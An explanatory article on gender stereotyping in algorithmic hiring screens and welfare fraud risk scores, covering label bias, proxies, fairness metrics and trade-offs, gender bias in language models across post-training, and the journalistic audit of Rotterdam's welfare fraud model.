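# Gender stereotyping in algorithmic hiring and welfare risk scoring

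## What hiring screens and welfare risk scores do

Employers use software to sort job applicants, and welfare agencies use it to choose which benefit recipients to check. In both settings, a program turns a person's file into a score, a rank or a yes-or-no answer that helps determine what happens to them next. Some of these programs have scored women and men differently because of patterns in each group's records, regardless of what the individual had done. Older systems often put women at a disadvantage. But many recent language models (systems trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to a prompt, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) favour women on average, though an average can hide opposite effects in different occupations.

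### From job advertisement to recruiter

Software may affect a woman's chances of getting a job before she applies. When an employer advertises on a social network or job site, the platform's software often selects which users see the advertisement, for instance by predicting who will click on it. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) lists this step among the economic decisions into which AI can carry gender bias. The employer has no record of a woman who never saw the advertisement, so comparing only the women and men who applied will miss her.

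If she does see it and applies, she enters screening, the early stage of hiring in which employers score, rank or reject applicants before an interview. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took evidence on this stage from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, some employers begin with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the country, and a wrong answer ends the application. Software may then parse her résumé, extracting her degree, past employers and dates from the free text into fields that a computer can compare. Another program may score the result against the job description and rank her among the other applicants.

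Graduates often have little on their résumés, so employers add tests. The ICO describes one company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 places and asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to take a personality assessment. Other employers use games that measure behaviour, or software that scores written answers and interview transcripts. Some tools evaluate the language, tone and content of an applicant's speech on video to predict a personality type. Privacy International's *AI-powered employment practices* raises the possibility that video platforms also collect facial or voice patterns. The ICO found no employer using AI to process such biometric data, for example to detect emotions.

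Most of this screening happens before the applicant deals with a person. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers are probably relying on solely automated decisions, including some who believe that their tools only support a recruiter's judgement. The problem is greatest with rejections. A recruiter who has 10,000 applications saves time by reading only the top of the list, so nobody notices when a good applicant is wrongly placed near the bottom. Employers volunteered the ICO's evidence, and the regulator did not study outcomes, so the report describes how the tools are used in hiring but does not show whom they harm.

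### From benefit file to investigation

A mother who receives income support and works a few hours a week gets a payment that depends on her earnings, her household and perhaps her savings, and the agency learns much of this from her. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares their policies, says in its *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026) that agencies worry about such payments because there are many transactions, the eligibility rules are complex, and officials find self-reported income or employment hard to verify. The OECD describes benefit fraud as deliberately misstating one's circumstances or failing to disclose a change in them, such as a new partner or undeclared income. Fraud requires deception, so a recipient who misreads a form and receives too much has made an error, although an agency may record both cases under the heading "irregularity".

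Welfare agencies don't have enough staff to check every file thoroughly, so many use risk to decide which ones to check. The agency gathers data on each recipient, and a program uses it to compute a risk score, a number that estimates how likely some outcome is, in this case an irregularity. The agency sorts recipients by score, and investigators start with the highest.

Welfare algorithms can use intimate data. Gabriel Geiger and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports requested source code, data and technical documents from authorities in five European countries. According to the Pulitzer Center, their investigation found algorithms that process data on recipients' mental health, language fluency, clothing and the nature of their sexual relations.

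If the mother in the example gets a high score, the agency may send her a letter asking for bank statements, interview her or visit her home. If the investigator finds an irregularity, the agency may cut her payments or demand money back. The European AI & Society Fund (2025), which finances campaigns against harmful uses of such systems, reports that people wrongly flagged as high risk have had their benefits cut and faced intrusive home visits. Its briefing establishes that these harms occur but does not show how common they are.

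Job centres use a related kind of score to decide whom to help. The OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* describes how profiling tools estimate a jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment at registration, using variables such as employment history and education. Staff use the estimate to direct training or counselling. An estimate that is too low can harm the jobseeker, who may then go without support.

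### Rules, trained models and language models

Three kinds of system can produce these results, and they go wrong in different ways.

The oldest kind applies handwritten rules or scorecards to a few recorded facts and produces a total or a yes or no. A scorecard might add two points for a missed appointment and three for a recent change of address, and send every file above four points to an investigator. Public authorities in Catalonia run a rule-based system for households that have fallen behind on energy bills. Civil servants upload the energy company's list of customers in arrears, and the program retrieves each household's income and other data, applies the legal criteria and drafts a report on whether the household qualifies for continued supply. By one estimate, more than half of eligible households had been missing out on help, and the system was meant to reach more of them. The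 OECD notes that the same inputs always yield the same answer, which lets people understand and challenge it. An official can read a fixed rule and see what it does, though the rule may still be a bad one.

Some models are trained on past cases instead of following such a list of rules. Developers assemble old files with their recorded outcomes, and a learning program adjusts the weight it gives to each item, or to combinations of items, until its predictions fit those outcomes as closely as it can. Given a new file, the finished model returns a number, such as a 72% chance of an irregularity. Rotterdam's welfare fraud model worked this way. The person using such a model typically sees a score or a place on a list, not the combination of facts behind it. If earlier investigators looked harder at some groups than at others, the old files will reflect that uneven scrutiny.

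General language models learn from vast amounts of general text instead of one employer's or agency's files. A recruiter can give such a model a job description and several résumés and ask it to rate each match out of ten, choose a shortlist or write summaries. The model replies in text, often with reasons, but those reasons may not describe how it arrived at the rating. The same prompt may also produce a different answer on a second try.

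Language models can also rank applicants without writing a word. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, simulated this method. The model converts the job description and every résumé into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. If *j* stands for the list belonging to the job and *r* for the list belonging to a résumé, a program computes the cosine of the angle between them:

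similarity = (*j* · *r*) / (|*j*| |*r*|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. A higher value means a closer match. Wilson and Caliskan then kept the most similar tenth of the résumés for each job. No step measures how well an applicant would do the work. Every word of the résumé, including the applicant's name, contributes to its numbers.

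All three kinds usually leave a person formally in charge, but this is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Wilson and Caliskan warn of automation bias, the tendency to treat a computer's output as objective and trust it over conflicting judgements from other sources. A recruiter or investigator may also share the prejudice reflected in the score and so see nothing to correct.

### Stereotypes, discrimination, labels and proxies

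Gender stereotyping means judging a person by what is believed or recorded about their gender instead of by facts about that person. For example, an employer stereotypes a woman if he marks her down for a job that involves a lot of travel because mothers in his firm have tended to refuse it, without finding out whether she has children or minds travelling. The generalisation may be true on average and still be wrong about her. Men can be stereotyped too, for instance when they apply to work in a nursery.

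The law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating people differently because of gender, as a program does if it subtracts a point from every application headed "Ms". Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts one gender at an unjustified disadvantage. For example, a rule that rejects everyone with a two-year gap in employment will exclude more women wherever women more often leave work to raise children, and the employer would have to show that the job justifies it. The corresponding terms in US law are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

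A label is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict, such as "hired" or "irregularity found". It often differs from what the user wants to know. For example, an employer wants people who will do the job well, but a model trained on the label "hired" predicts whom earlier recruiters would have chosen.

A proxy is a variable that carries information about gender without stating it. Part-time work is a proxy in any country where most part-time workers are women, and a degree from a women's college is a stronger one. Wilson and Caliskan add that first names, locations and even word choice can signal identity, and they consider it infeasible to remove all such signals from a résumé. Some of these signals are also relevant to the job. For example, an engineering degree from a women's college shows an applicant's training as well as her gender. Deleting the gender field therefore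 removes the most obvious route to unequal treatment but leaves others open.

### What a wrong score costs

A high score counts in a job applicant's favor but marks a welfare recipient as a fraud risk, so a system biased against women scores them too low in hiring and too high in fraud detection.

An applicant wrongly rejected by a screen loses a chance at a job and seldom learns why. The ICO found that most of the privacy notices it reviewed were too vague to tell applicants how employers were processing their data. The applicant may limit the damage by applying elsewhere, unless the next employer uses a similar tool.

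A recipient whom a risk score wrongly flags must produce documents and perhaps let an official into her home, while the income she lives on may be in doubt. She cannot take her claim to a competing welfare agency. Even if the investigation clears her, she has lost time and privacy. How much error a system can tolerate therefore depends on what follows a flag. The OECD (2025) makes this point about software for predicting domestic violence, where false alarms matter less when police use the prediction to decide which call to answer first than when it triggers more severe action. The same holds for benefits, where one agency may respond to a high score with a phone call and another with a home visit.

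### How widely employers and agencies use these tools

The most detailed recent figures on hiring come from SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, which surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Human-resources departments used AI in 39% of respondents' organisations, and 27% of organisations used it in recruiting, more than in any other area of personnel work. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Big employers also attract many applications, so an applicant may encounter AI more often than the 27% suggests, but that figure covers scheduling interviews and placing advertisements as well as ranking people. The percentages are approximate because SHRM did not weight its results to match employers at large, and its report gives the number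 of respondents as both 1,908 and 1,722.

The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of British employers by the Institute of Student Employers, in which 70% expected to increase their use of AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years. The broadest official figure for the European Union covers AI used for any purpose and doesn't measure its use in hiring. According to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, 20% of businesses used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021.

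The European Commission's *Trends in PES* (2026) reports that 63% of the public employment services in its European network use AI to profile jobseekers or match them to vacancies. This figure combines the two uses.

Figures on benefit checking are much poorer. The OECD lists fraud detection as a common use of AI in social protection. It cites a European catalogue that by May 2025 listed 58 uses by national governments in the EU, 40 by local governments and 17 by regional ones. The catalogue covers all of social protection, including chatbots, and a list of known projects cannot show what share of agencies score their recipients. Many of the projects were small trials. Such counts may also omit hand-written scorecards, because officials do not always regard them as AI.

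### What each kind of evidence can see

Researchers have studied these systems in several ways, partly because employers and agencies rarely let outsiders examine them. Theoretical work explains how a label, a proxy or a difference between groups can produce unequal scores, and which definitions of fairness a system can meet at the same time. It cannot establish that a particular agency's system produces unequal scores in these ways.

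The most direct way to test how gender affects a score is to inspect the model. With a copy of it, a researcher can change "man" to "woman" in a file, leave everything else alone and compare the two scores. This shows how the model behaves but not what caseworkers did with its output. Outcome records show who got an interview or was investigated, but the women and men in them differ in more than gender, so a gap between their rates could have several explanations. The records also omit people who never saw the job advertisement or were never investigated.

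Field experiments remove much of that ambiguity. Researchers send real employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent gender, or buy real advertisements and record who sees them. They can then attribute a difference to gender, but often can't tell whether a program or a recruiter produced it. Researchers can also test language models alone by submitting the same résumé under a woman's and a man's name thousands of times at little cost. But they have to invent the prompt and the cut-off that an employer would use, and the company behind the model may replace it within months.

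## How a model learns to treat women and men differently, and how the difference is measured

A program can score women and men differently without anyone intending it. When developers train a model on an employer's or agency's own records, the difference usually originates in those records. General-purpose language models pick up gender patterns from the text they learn from and from the further training that turns them into assistants.

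### Labels that record earlier choices

Suppose 100 women and 100 equally good men applied for the same kind of job, and recruiters hired 20 of the women and 30 of the men. If gender is the only difference recorded in their files, a model trained on the label "hired" will give a new woman a 20% chance of being hired and a new man a 30% chance. These figures correctly predict what those recruiters would do, so testing the model against their old decisions will not reveal a problem. The best-known example is Amazon's abandoned résumé tool, described in a later section.

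Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use the term "label bias" for the problem that arises when developers can observe an outcome only imperfectly. They see no easy solution, because the flawed record is often the only one available. Developers can sometimes switch to an outcome that leaves less room for discretion. In criminal justice, some predict arrests for violent crime instead of arrests for minor offences, where police treat groups less evenly. An employer could train a model to predict job performance instead of hiring decisions, although a manager's rating is also a human judgement.

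### Labels that exist only for some people

An agency learns of an irregularity only if it investigates, and an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them. The training data therefore leaves out most of the people the model will later score, and the people it includes may be unusual.

Lighthouse Reports describes how this can mislead a model, using a hypothetical agency that finds many of its female cases through anonymous tips. As an illustration, suppose that 20% of women and 20% of men on benefits have an irregularity. The agency checks 100 women it has received tips about and, because the tips are good, finds an irregularity in 50 cases. It also checks 100 men picked at random and finds an irregularity in 20. In the training data, half of the women are now labelled "irregularity found", compared with a fifth of the men. If the files don't record who was reported in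 a tip, the model that fits them best will score a woman at 50% and a man at 20%.

Every label in this example is accurate, and the investigators may have treated everyone fairly. But the agency will also score women about whom it has received no tip, and the model will give each of them a score of 50% too. Training only on people picked at random would avoid this error. Rotterdam, whose model the next section examines, mixed random checks with tips and campaigns aimed at particular groups.

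### Thin data and surviving proxies

A model can also make errors because its training data include too few people from one group. If a firm has employed four women as engineers and two of them left within a year, a model may predict that female engineers have a 50% chance of leaving within a year. Rotterdam's training data included 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have included about 880. Unrepresentative data matter most when the same facts predict different outcomes for women and men. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that if gender added nothing to a prediction, developers could in principle train a model on men alone and it would work for women.

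When developers delete the gender field, other fields can act as proxies and preserve its whole effect. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) describe the extreme case in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* Let *x* be all the other fields in a file and *z* be gender. If some calculation *g* recovers gender from the other fields, so that *z* = *g*(*x*), then any scoring rule *f*(*x*, *z*) can be rewritten as *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)). The new rule gives everyone the same score as the old one without taking gender as an input.

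Real files usually reveal gender only in part. Suppose that in the example with the tips, 60 of the 100 women and 10 of the 100 men work part-time, and that part-time work has nothing to do with irregularities within either gender. The developers delete gender but keep part-time work. Part-timers have an irregularity rate of 46% (32 of 70) and everyone else has a rate of 29% (38 of 130), because most part-timers are women. A model trained on these files will give women an average score of 39% and men 31%. Deleting gender narrows the gap from 30 points to 8, but the 10 men who work part-time now get the same inflated score as the part-time women.

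### Feedback from one round to the next

Agencies retrain their models on new cases that the old model helped choose. Lighthouse Reports warns that targeting a group more closely can then reinforce the original bias. The strength of this effect depends on how developers handle people who were never checked.

Suppose there are 1,000 women and 1,000 men, again with a true irregularity rate of 20% in both groups. The agency follows its faulty model, checks 200 of the women and none of the men, and finds 40 irregularities. If the developers add only the checked women to the old files, the women's recorded rate falls from 50% to 30% (90 of 300). The error shrinks, though the agency has learned nothing new about men. But if the developers build a new data set from all 2,000 people and count everyone unchecked as having no irregularities, the recorded rate will be 4% for women and zero for men,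 and the next model will again direct investigators to women.

A similar problem is harder to notice in hiring. When the model wrongly rejects an applicant, the employer never sees how well that person would have done the job, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the score.

### What language models absorb from text

A general language model starts by learning to predict the next word in its training text. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" more often than "he" does, a model that predicts well must reproduce the difference.

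Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (*How Far Can Bias Go?*, 2024) could follow this process in the model OLMo because its developers had published its training text. The researchers sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in the same sentence as the job title. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The researchers then had the model write about each occupation using prompts that did not mention gender. Women appeared even less often in the output of the base model (the version before any further training) than in its training text.

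Developers then post-train the base model on example answers, on judgements about which of two answers is better, and often on tasks whose results a program can check. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked successive versions of the newer OLMo 3 to write stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. The odds that the model would make the worker a woman (the chance of a woman divided by the chance of a man) were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage of post-training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third.

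The occupational pattern survived this shift, so a language model can favour women on average and still associate carpentry with men. The odds of a woman were about eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter as for an artist. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports similar persistence in a small model, OLMo 2 1B, on a test that pairs a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one. A score of 0.5 on this test would mean no preference for the stereotype, and the model's gender score stayed close to 0.65 throughout post-training.

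### Does post-training make models favour women in hiring?

Two studies that tested hiring directly found that post-training shifts models towards choosing women, but they disagree about how much. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten base models with their post-trained versions, using invented candidates whose files stated their gender. Post-training raised the advantage for women about fivefold, which works out to the models choosing a woman roughly 3% more often than an otherwise identical man before post-training and roughly 13% more often after it. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) also compared ten such pairs of models, but signalled gender through first names and had each model choose between two candidates. Post-training moved the callback rate towards women by only 1.1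 percentage points, or 0.5 points when one model, Nemotron Nano 3, was excluded.

The two studies may disagree partly because they signalled gender differently, since a line stating a candidate's gender is a clearer signal than a name. They also used different sets of models and occupations. Both found that the contents of the file had little effect on base models' choices. In Wang and colleagues' tests, qualifications hardly affected those choices, and post-training increased the weight of every qualification several-fold. A base model that chooses almost at random will show almost no bias, so some of the "amplification" may occur because post-training makes the model's choices depend on the file.

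Nobody has yet shown why post-training pushes models towards women. Thaler and colleagues suspected the tuning data. In the example answers used to tune the first OLMo, 61% of the gendered associations with occupations were male, but this was more balanced than in the original text, and the answers marked as better leaned less towards men than the rejected ones. Gadhia and colleagues checked the same explanation for OLMo 3 and found it too weak, because female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% in the example answers and most mentions of the 15 occupations leaned male.

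The reward model, a separate program that grades a language model's answers during post-training, may also be a source of gender bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models and found no common direction of gender bias. One was almost neutral between female and male versions of a sentence, but on a second test it had the strongest preference of the five for stereotyped continuations, which a developer who ran only the first test would have missed.

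### Five ways to measure a difference

In the formulas below, *d* = 1 means the system flags or selects a person, *G* is the person's gender, *Y* = 1 means the person really has the outcome being predicted, and *S* is the score. P(A | B) is the share of people with A among those with B.

Statistical parity requires equal rates of selection or flagging:

P(*d* = 1 | *G* = woman) = P(*d* = 1 | *G* = man)

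Anyone with a list of decisions and genders can check this. But a gap may arise because the women in the files are younger, say, and the model scores young people higher. Controlled statistical parity therefore compares women and men who share all other recorded characteristics, *C*:

P(*d* = 1 | *G* = woman, *C* = *c*) = P(*d* = 1 | *G* = man, *C* = *c*)

A researcher with a copy of the model can change only the gender in each file and check whether the output changes. This test doesn't detect proxies for gender, such as part-time work, because it holds them fixed. A model with no gender field always passes.

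The impact ratio expresses unequal selection as a fraction:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most selected group

If an employer advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by US regulators, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adapted this ratio to language models because New York City requires it in audits of hiring software. The ratio can mislead when the outcome is unwelcome. If an agency flags 10% of women and 5% of men for a check, women are twice as likely to be flagged, but the ratio calculated from the people not flagged is 90/95, or about 0.95, well above the 0.8 threshold.

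None of these three measures takes account of whether the system was right. The false positive rate does, by counting wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone who does not have the outcome:

false positive rate for group *g* = P(*d* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *g*)

Its counterpart, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses. Calibration starts from the score instead, and requires that each score mean the same actual chance for both genders:

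P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = woman) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = man), for every score *s*

Both measures require the true outcome, including for people the system did not flag. An agency that investigates only its high scorers doesn't have that information for everyone else.

### Why a score cannot pass every test

Suppose an agency scores 900 women and 900 men. In its records, the base rate of irregularities is 30% for women and 20% for men. The agency scores each person "high" or "low" and flags everyone who scores high. Among both women and men, 40% of those who score high have an irregularity, as do 10% of those who score low, so the score is calibrated. These rates imply that 600 women and 300 men score high.

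| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 900 | 900 |
| Flagged, with an irregularity | 240 | 120 |
| Flagged, without one | 360 | 180 |
| Not flagged, with an irregularity | 30 | 60 |
| Not flagged, without one | 270 | 540 |
| False positive rate | 360/630 = 57% | 180/720 = 25% |
| False negative rate | 30/270 = 11% | 60/180 = 33% |

An innocent woman is more than twice as likely to be investigated as an innocent man, but the agency can correctly reply that a high score means the same thing for both.

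The same dispute broke out in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants than for white ones, and its defenders replied that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings went together. Write *p* for a group's base rate, FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the share of flagged people who really have the outcome. Then, for any group and any yes-or-no prediction:

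FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

PPV is 40% for both genders in the example, so the middle term is 1.5 for both. The first term is 0.43 for women and 0.25 for men, so if the false negative rates were equal, the false positive rates would have to differ. When base rates differ and a flag is equally reliable for both groups, the groups must differ in at least one of the two error rates, unless the prediction is perfect.

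Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores with any number of values. Their three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't have it do too. A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates. Even nearly meeting them requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it also applies to scores a caseworker assigns by judgment.

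An agency can still choose which measure to equalise. To bring the women's false positive rate down to 25%, it could investigate about 262 of the 600 high-scoring women, chosen at random. It would then miss 61% of the women with an irregularity, compared with 33% of the men, and would leave about 338 women uninvestigated while investigating every man with the same 40% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel object to such corrections. They would usually apply one threshold to everybody, set by weighing the benefits of acting against the drawbacks, and accept the resulting error rates.

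*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases the choice of which error rate to equalize on how the score is used. If a flag only triggers a second look, equal false negative rates may matter most. If it leads to detention, equal false positive rates matter more, because each false positive detains someone who would not have offended. Benefit checks vary and can resemble either case.

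### Real differences, or differences in who was checked

The base rates of 30% and 20% in the example came from the agency's records, and they could be true. Women on benefits might more often have irregular hours or changing households, which would give them more changes to report and more chances to make a mistake. In that case, Corbett-Davies and Goel argue, an accurate score should produce unequal false positive rates. A group with more people above the threshold will also have more people above it who turn out to have done nothing wrong, even if the agency holds everyone to the same standard. The issue is especially serious for gender in criminal justice, where base rates differ far more between men and women than between racial groups, according to *Fairness in machine learning* (2020).

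But the records could also show 30% because the agency looked harder at women or had better leads on them. A calibration check would not reveal this. In the example with the tips, the model scored women at 50% and men at 20%, which matched the shares of women and men in the files who had an irregularity. The model is perfectly calibrated on those files even though it is badly wrong about women in general. Its false positive rate would be unreliable too, because the people counted as having no irregularity come from the same unrepresentative selection.

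To find out which reading is right, the agency has to investigate a random sample of women and men, including people with low scores, and compare what it finds. More analysis of the same files can't answer the question. Lighthouse Reports similarly says of its own work that tests of error rates would be most relevant on randomly selected recipients.

### Whether deleting gender helps

Deleting gender, the obvious remedy, helps somewhat when the labels are bad. In the example with the tips, it cut a false gap from 30 points to 8. If the files had contained no proxies for gender, it would have closed the gap completely, but the model would have scored everyone at 35%.

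Deleting gender causes problems when developers also want to select women and men at equal rates. Some methods use gender during training to even out the rates, then withhold it when the program scores new people. Lipton and colleagues simulated such a method on 2,000 invented job applicants. The women averaged 5 years of experience and the men 11, past hiring had depended on experience alone, and the files also recorded hair length. The program brought the rates close together by favouring long hair. It rejected some short-haired women whom a rule based on experience would have hired, and it hired some long-haired men in their place. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) recounts a test by the same researchers on graduate admissions in computer science. In that test, the program favoured applicants in subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction,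 over those in machine learning.

Lipton and colleagues show that an employer who wants to select women and men at equal rates loses less accuracy by using gender openly than by relying on proxies for it. The employer ranks women and men separately by predicted performance and sets a cut-off for each group. The women predicted to perform best are then selected first, regardless of proxies such as hair length. However, this openly treats women and men differently, and its legal status is disputed.

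Including gender can also make predictions more accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel looked at COMPAS scores, which ignore gender, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with a score of seven, fewer than 50% of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who treated the scores as equivalent would detain women who posed less risk than some of the men the judge released. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for women and men. Chouldechova cites similar early findings for a federal tool, which was calibrated by race but not by gender.

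The case for keeping gender in the model depends on accurate labels. If police are quicker to arrest men than women for the same conduct, some of the Broward County gap reflects policing, and a model that includes gender will build that difference in arrests into the score. In the example with the tips, keeping gender produced the worst result. So a developer should keep gender in the model only with evidence, preferably from random checks, that the recorded difference is real. The agency or employer needs to record gender even if the model doesn't use it, because without it nobody can calculate selection rates, error rates or calibration separately for women and men.

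## Inside Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

The Dutch city of Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it used a trained model to help choose whose benefits to re-examine. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED later obtained a working copy and tested how it scored women and men.

The consultancy Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. Each year its data scientists trained a new model, then scored and ranked every recipient. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* treats the top tenth of scores as high risk, as the city's code does. That would be about 3,000 people, but the city typically investigated only the 1,000 to 1,500 with the highest scores.

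Rotterdam investigated up to 6,000 people a year, and the model picked at most a third of them, according to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), a republished WIRED article. Staff chose others by theme, such as single men living in a certain neighbourhood.

One of the people the model flagged was Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill 61-year-old woman. In 2021 she had to explain to investigators the €150 her brother had sent her for her sixtieth birthday. They took more than five months to close the case and found no wrongdoing.

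### From 315 inputs to one score

The model used 315 pieces of information about each recipient, including age, sex, language, neighbourhood and the length of the person's last relationship. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), another republished WIRED article, reports that 54 of these came from caseworkers' subjective assessments. Where a caseworker could write a general comment, the city recorded a 1 for any comment and a 0 for a blank, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score.

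The city trained the model on data from 12,707 people it had already investigated. Each person's label recorded whether investigators had found a breach of the rules, including honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud.

The model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this person a woman?", in which each answer determines the next question and the last one leads to a number. Rotterdam's trees had up to nine questions each. During training, the program built one tree, measured where its predictions were wrong, and built the next tree to reduce those errors. It stopped at 500. To score a new file *x*, the model adds the numbers from all the trees, *t*₁ to *t*₅₀₀, and rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1:

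score(*x*) = rescale[*t*₁(*x*) + *t*₂(*x*) + … + *t*₅₀₀(*x*)]

A decision tree that splits on sex sends women and men down different branches, where the next variables may differ too. For example, the next split might depend on children for women and on Dutch language skills for men. Being a woman can therefore raise one person's score a lot, raise another's slightly and lower a third's, rather than adding a fixed amount.

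### How journalists obtained the model

Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, as it recounts in *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code. The city also released the model's list of inputs, its performance evaluations and the data scientists' handbook. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* describes a partial audit based on this material. The journalists still needed the trained model to calculate scores. The city agreed to hand it over in autumn 2022, after they raised the possibility of going to court.

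Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but sent charts showing the distribution of each input's values. In the charts' source code, the journalists found the real training records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said that "this should not have happened" and asked for the data to be deleted. Lighthouse Reports took legal and privacy advice and decided to keep the records for its analysis and delete them after publication.

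The records did not include the result of each investigation or the reason the city had chosen that person.

### Comparing women with men

Lighthouse Reports ran two tests on these records. To test statistical parity, the journalists scored the records unchanged and compared the women's scores with the men's. To test controlled statistical parity, they made two copies of the dataset, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Any difference between a person's two scores could come only from the gender field.

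They repeated both tests on synthetic data, a set of computer-generated recipients designed to resemble the real ones, to check that the results did not depend on running the model on the files the city had used to train it.

| | Files as recorded | Same files, only gender changed |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, training data | Women 0.01 higher | Women almost 0.02 higher |
| High-risk group, training data | Women overrepresented | Men underrepresented |
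| Synthetic data | Men slightly more likely to be flagged | Being a woman clearly raises the score |

The most quoted result is that women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged as high-risk. The model flagged about 113 of every 1,000 women and 90 of every 1,000 men, which are 1.13 and 0.90 times the expected rate of 10%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives the 1.25. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures straight after a sentence about the second test but does not state which test they belong to, and they could fit either. The second test does not require the two rates to average 10% overall. The first does, and they would if about 43% of the files belonged to women.

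The average gap grew when only gender changed because women's other characteristics tended to lower their scores relative to men's, which had partly offset the effect of gender. Lighthouse Reports suggests that women may have had better Dutch. An official who looked only at who was flagged would have underestimated the effect of the gender field, and in the synthetic data would have concluded that the model was slightly harder on men.

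Parents showed the opposite pattern. In the unaltered files, they appeared in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times the expected rate. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the parents' overrepresentation therefore came from facts that tend to accompany having children, such as having been in a relationship.

Lighthouse Reports describes the gender difference as small but statistically significant. With more than 12,000 people scored twice, even a trivial difference could be statistically significant, so the size of the gap matters more than its statistical significance.

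### Gender beside age, language and money

Age had more than five times the effect of gender. Changing only people's ages moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with the young scoring highest. The city's own evaluation also ranked age as by far the most important input.

Language also mattered more. About 20 inputs described a person's languages or progress in Dutch. When the journalists gave everyone poor Dutch in one copy of the data and good Dutch in another, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people in the first copy. In the unaltered data, people who had struggled financially were more than twice as likely to be flagged as people who had not.

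These effects could combine. The journalists tested different combinations of gender, children, relationship history and financial problems, and women with children, a two-year relationship and 500 days of financial difficulty had the highest average score. Mothers in financial difficulty were almost three times as likely to be flagged as men with the opposite characteristics. Gender accounted for only part of this gap. Changing a parent from a man to a woman added 0.018 to the average score, and for people without children the difference was 0.022.

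Adding youth or a migrant background raised the scores further. When the journalists gave everyone in the data the profile of a 28-year-old mother in financial difficulty, more than 28% passed a threshold that 10% had passed before. With the profile of a migrant mother, more than 26% passed it, over five times the share for a single Dutch man. With that of a migrant man with poor Dutch and several flatmates, more than 16% did.

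The Pulitzer Center article shows how each trait in the mother's profile affects her rank on the city's list. It starts with a typical 30-year-old man ranked 16,815th out of 30,000, where a higher number means closer to investigation. Changing the man to a woman adds 4,542 places. Having two children adds 2,134, the end of a long relationship adds 3,267, and trouble paying bills adds 1,959. Together, these changes put the single mother well past 27,000, where the top tenth begins.

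Counting places exaggerates the effect of gender, which looks like the largest of these steps, because scores bunch together in the middle of the list and a given rise in score overtakes more people there than near the top. Lighthouse Reports did not have the real list, so it simulated one, assuming that scores followed a bell curve with the average and spread the city had reported. On such a curve, moving up 1,959 places for unpaid bills takes a slightly bigger rise in score than moving up 4,542 places for gender.

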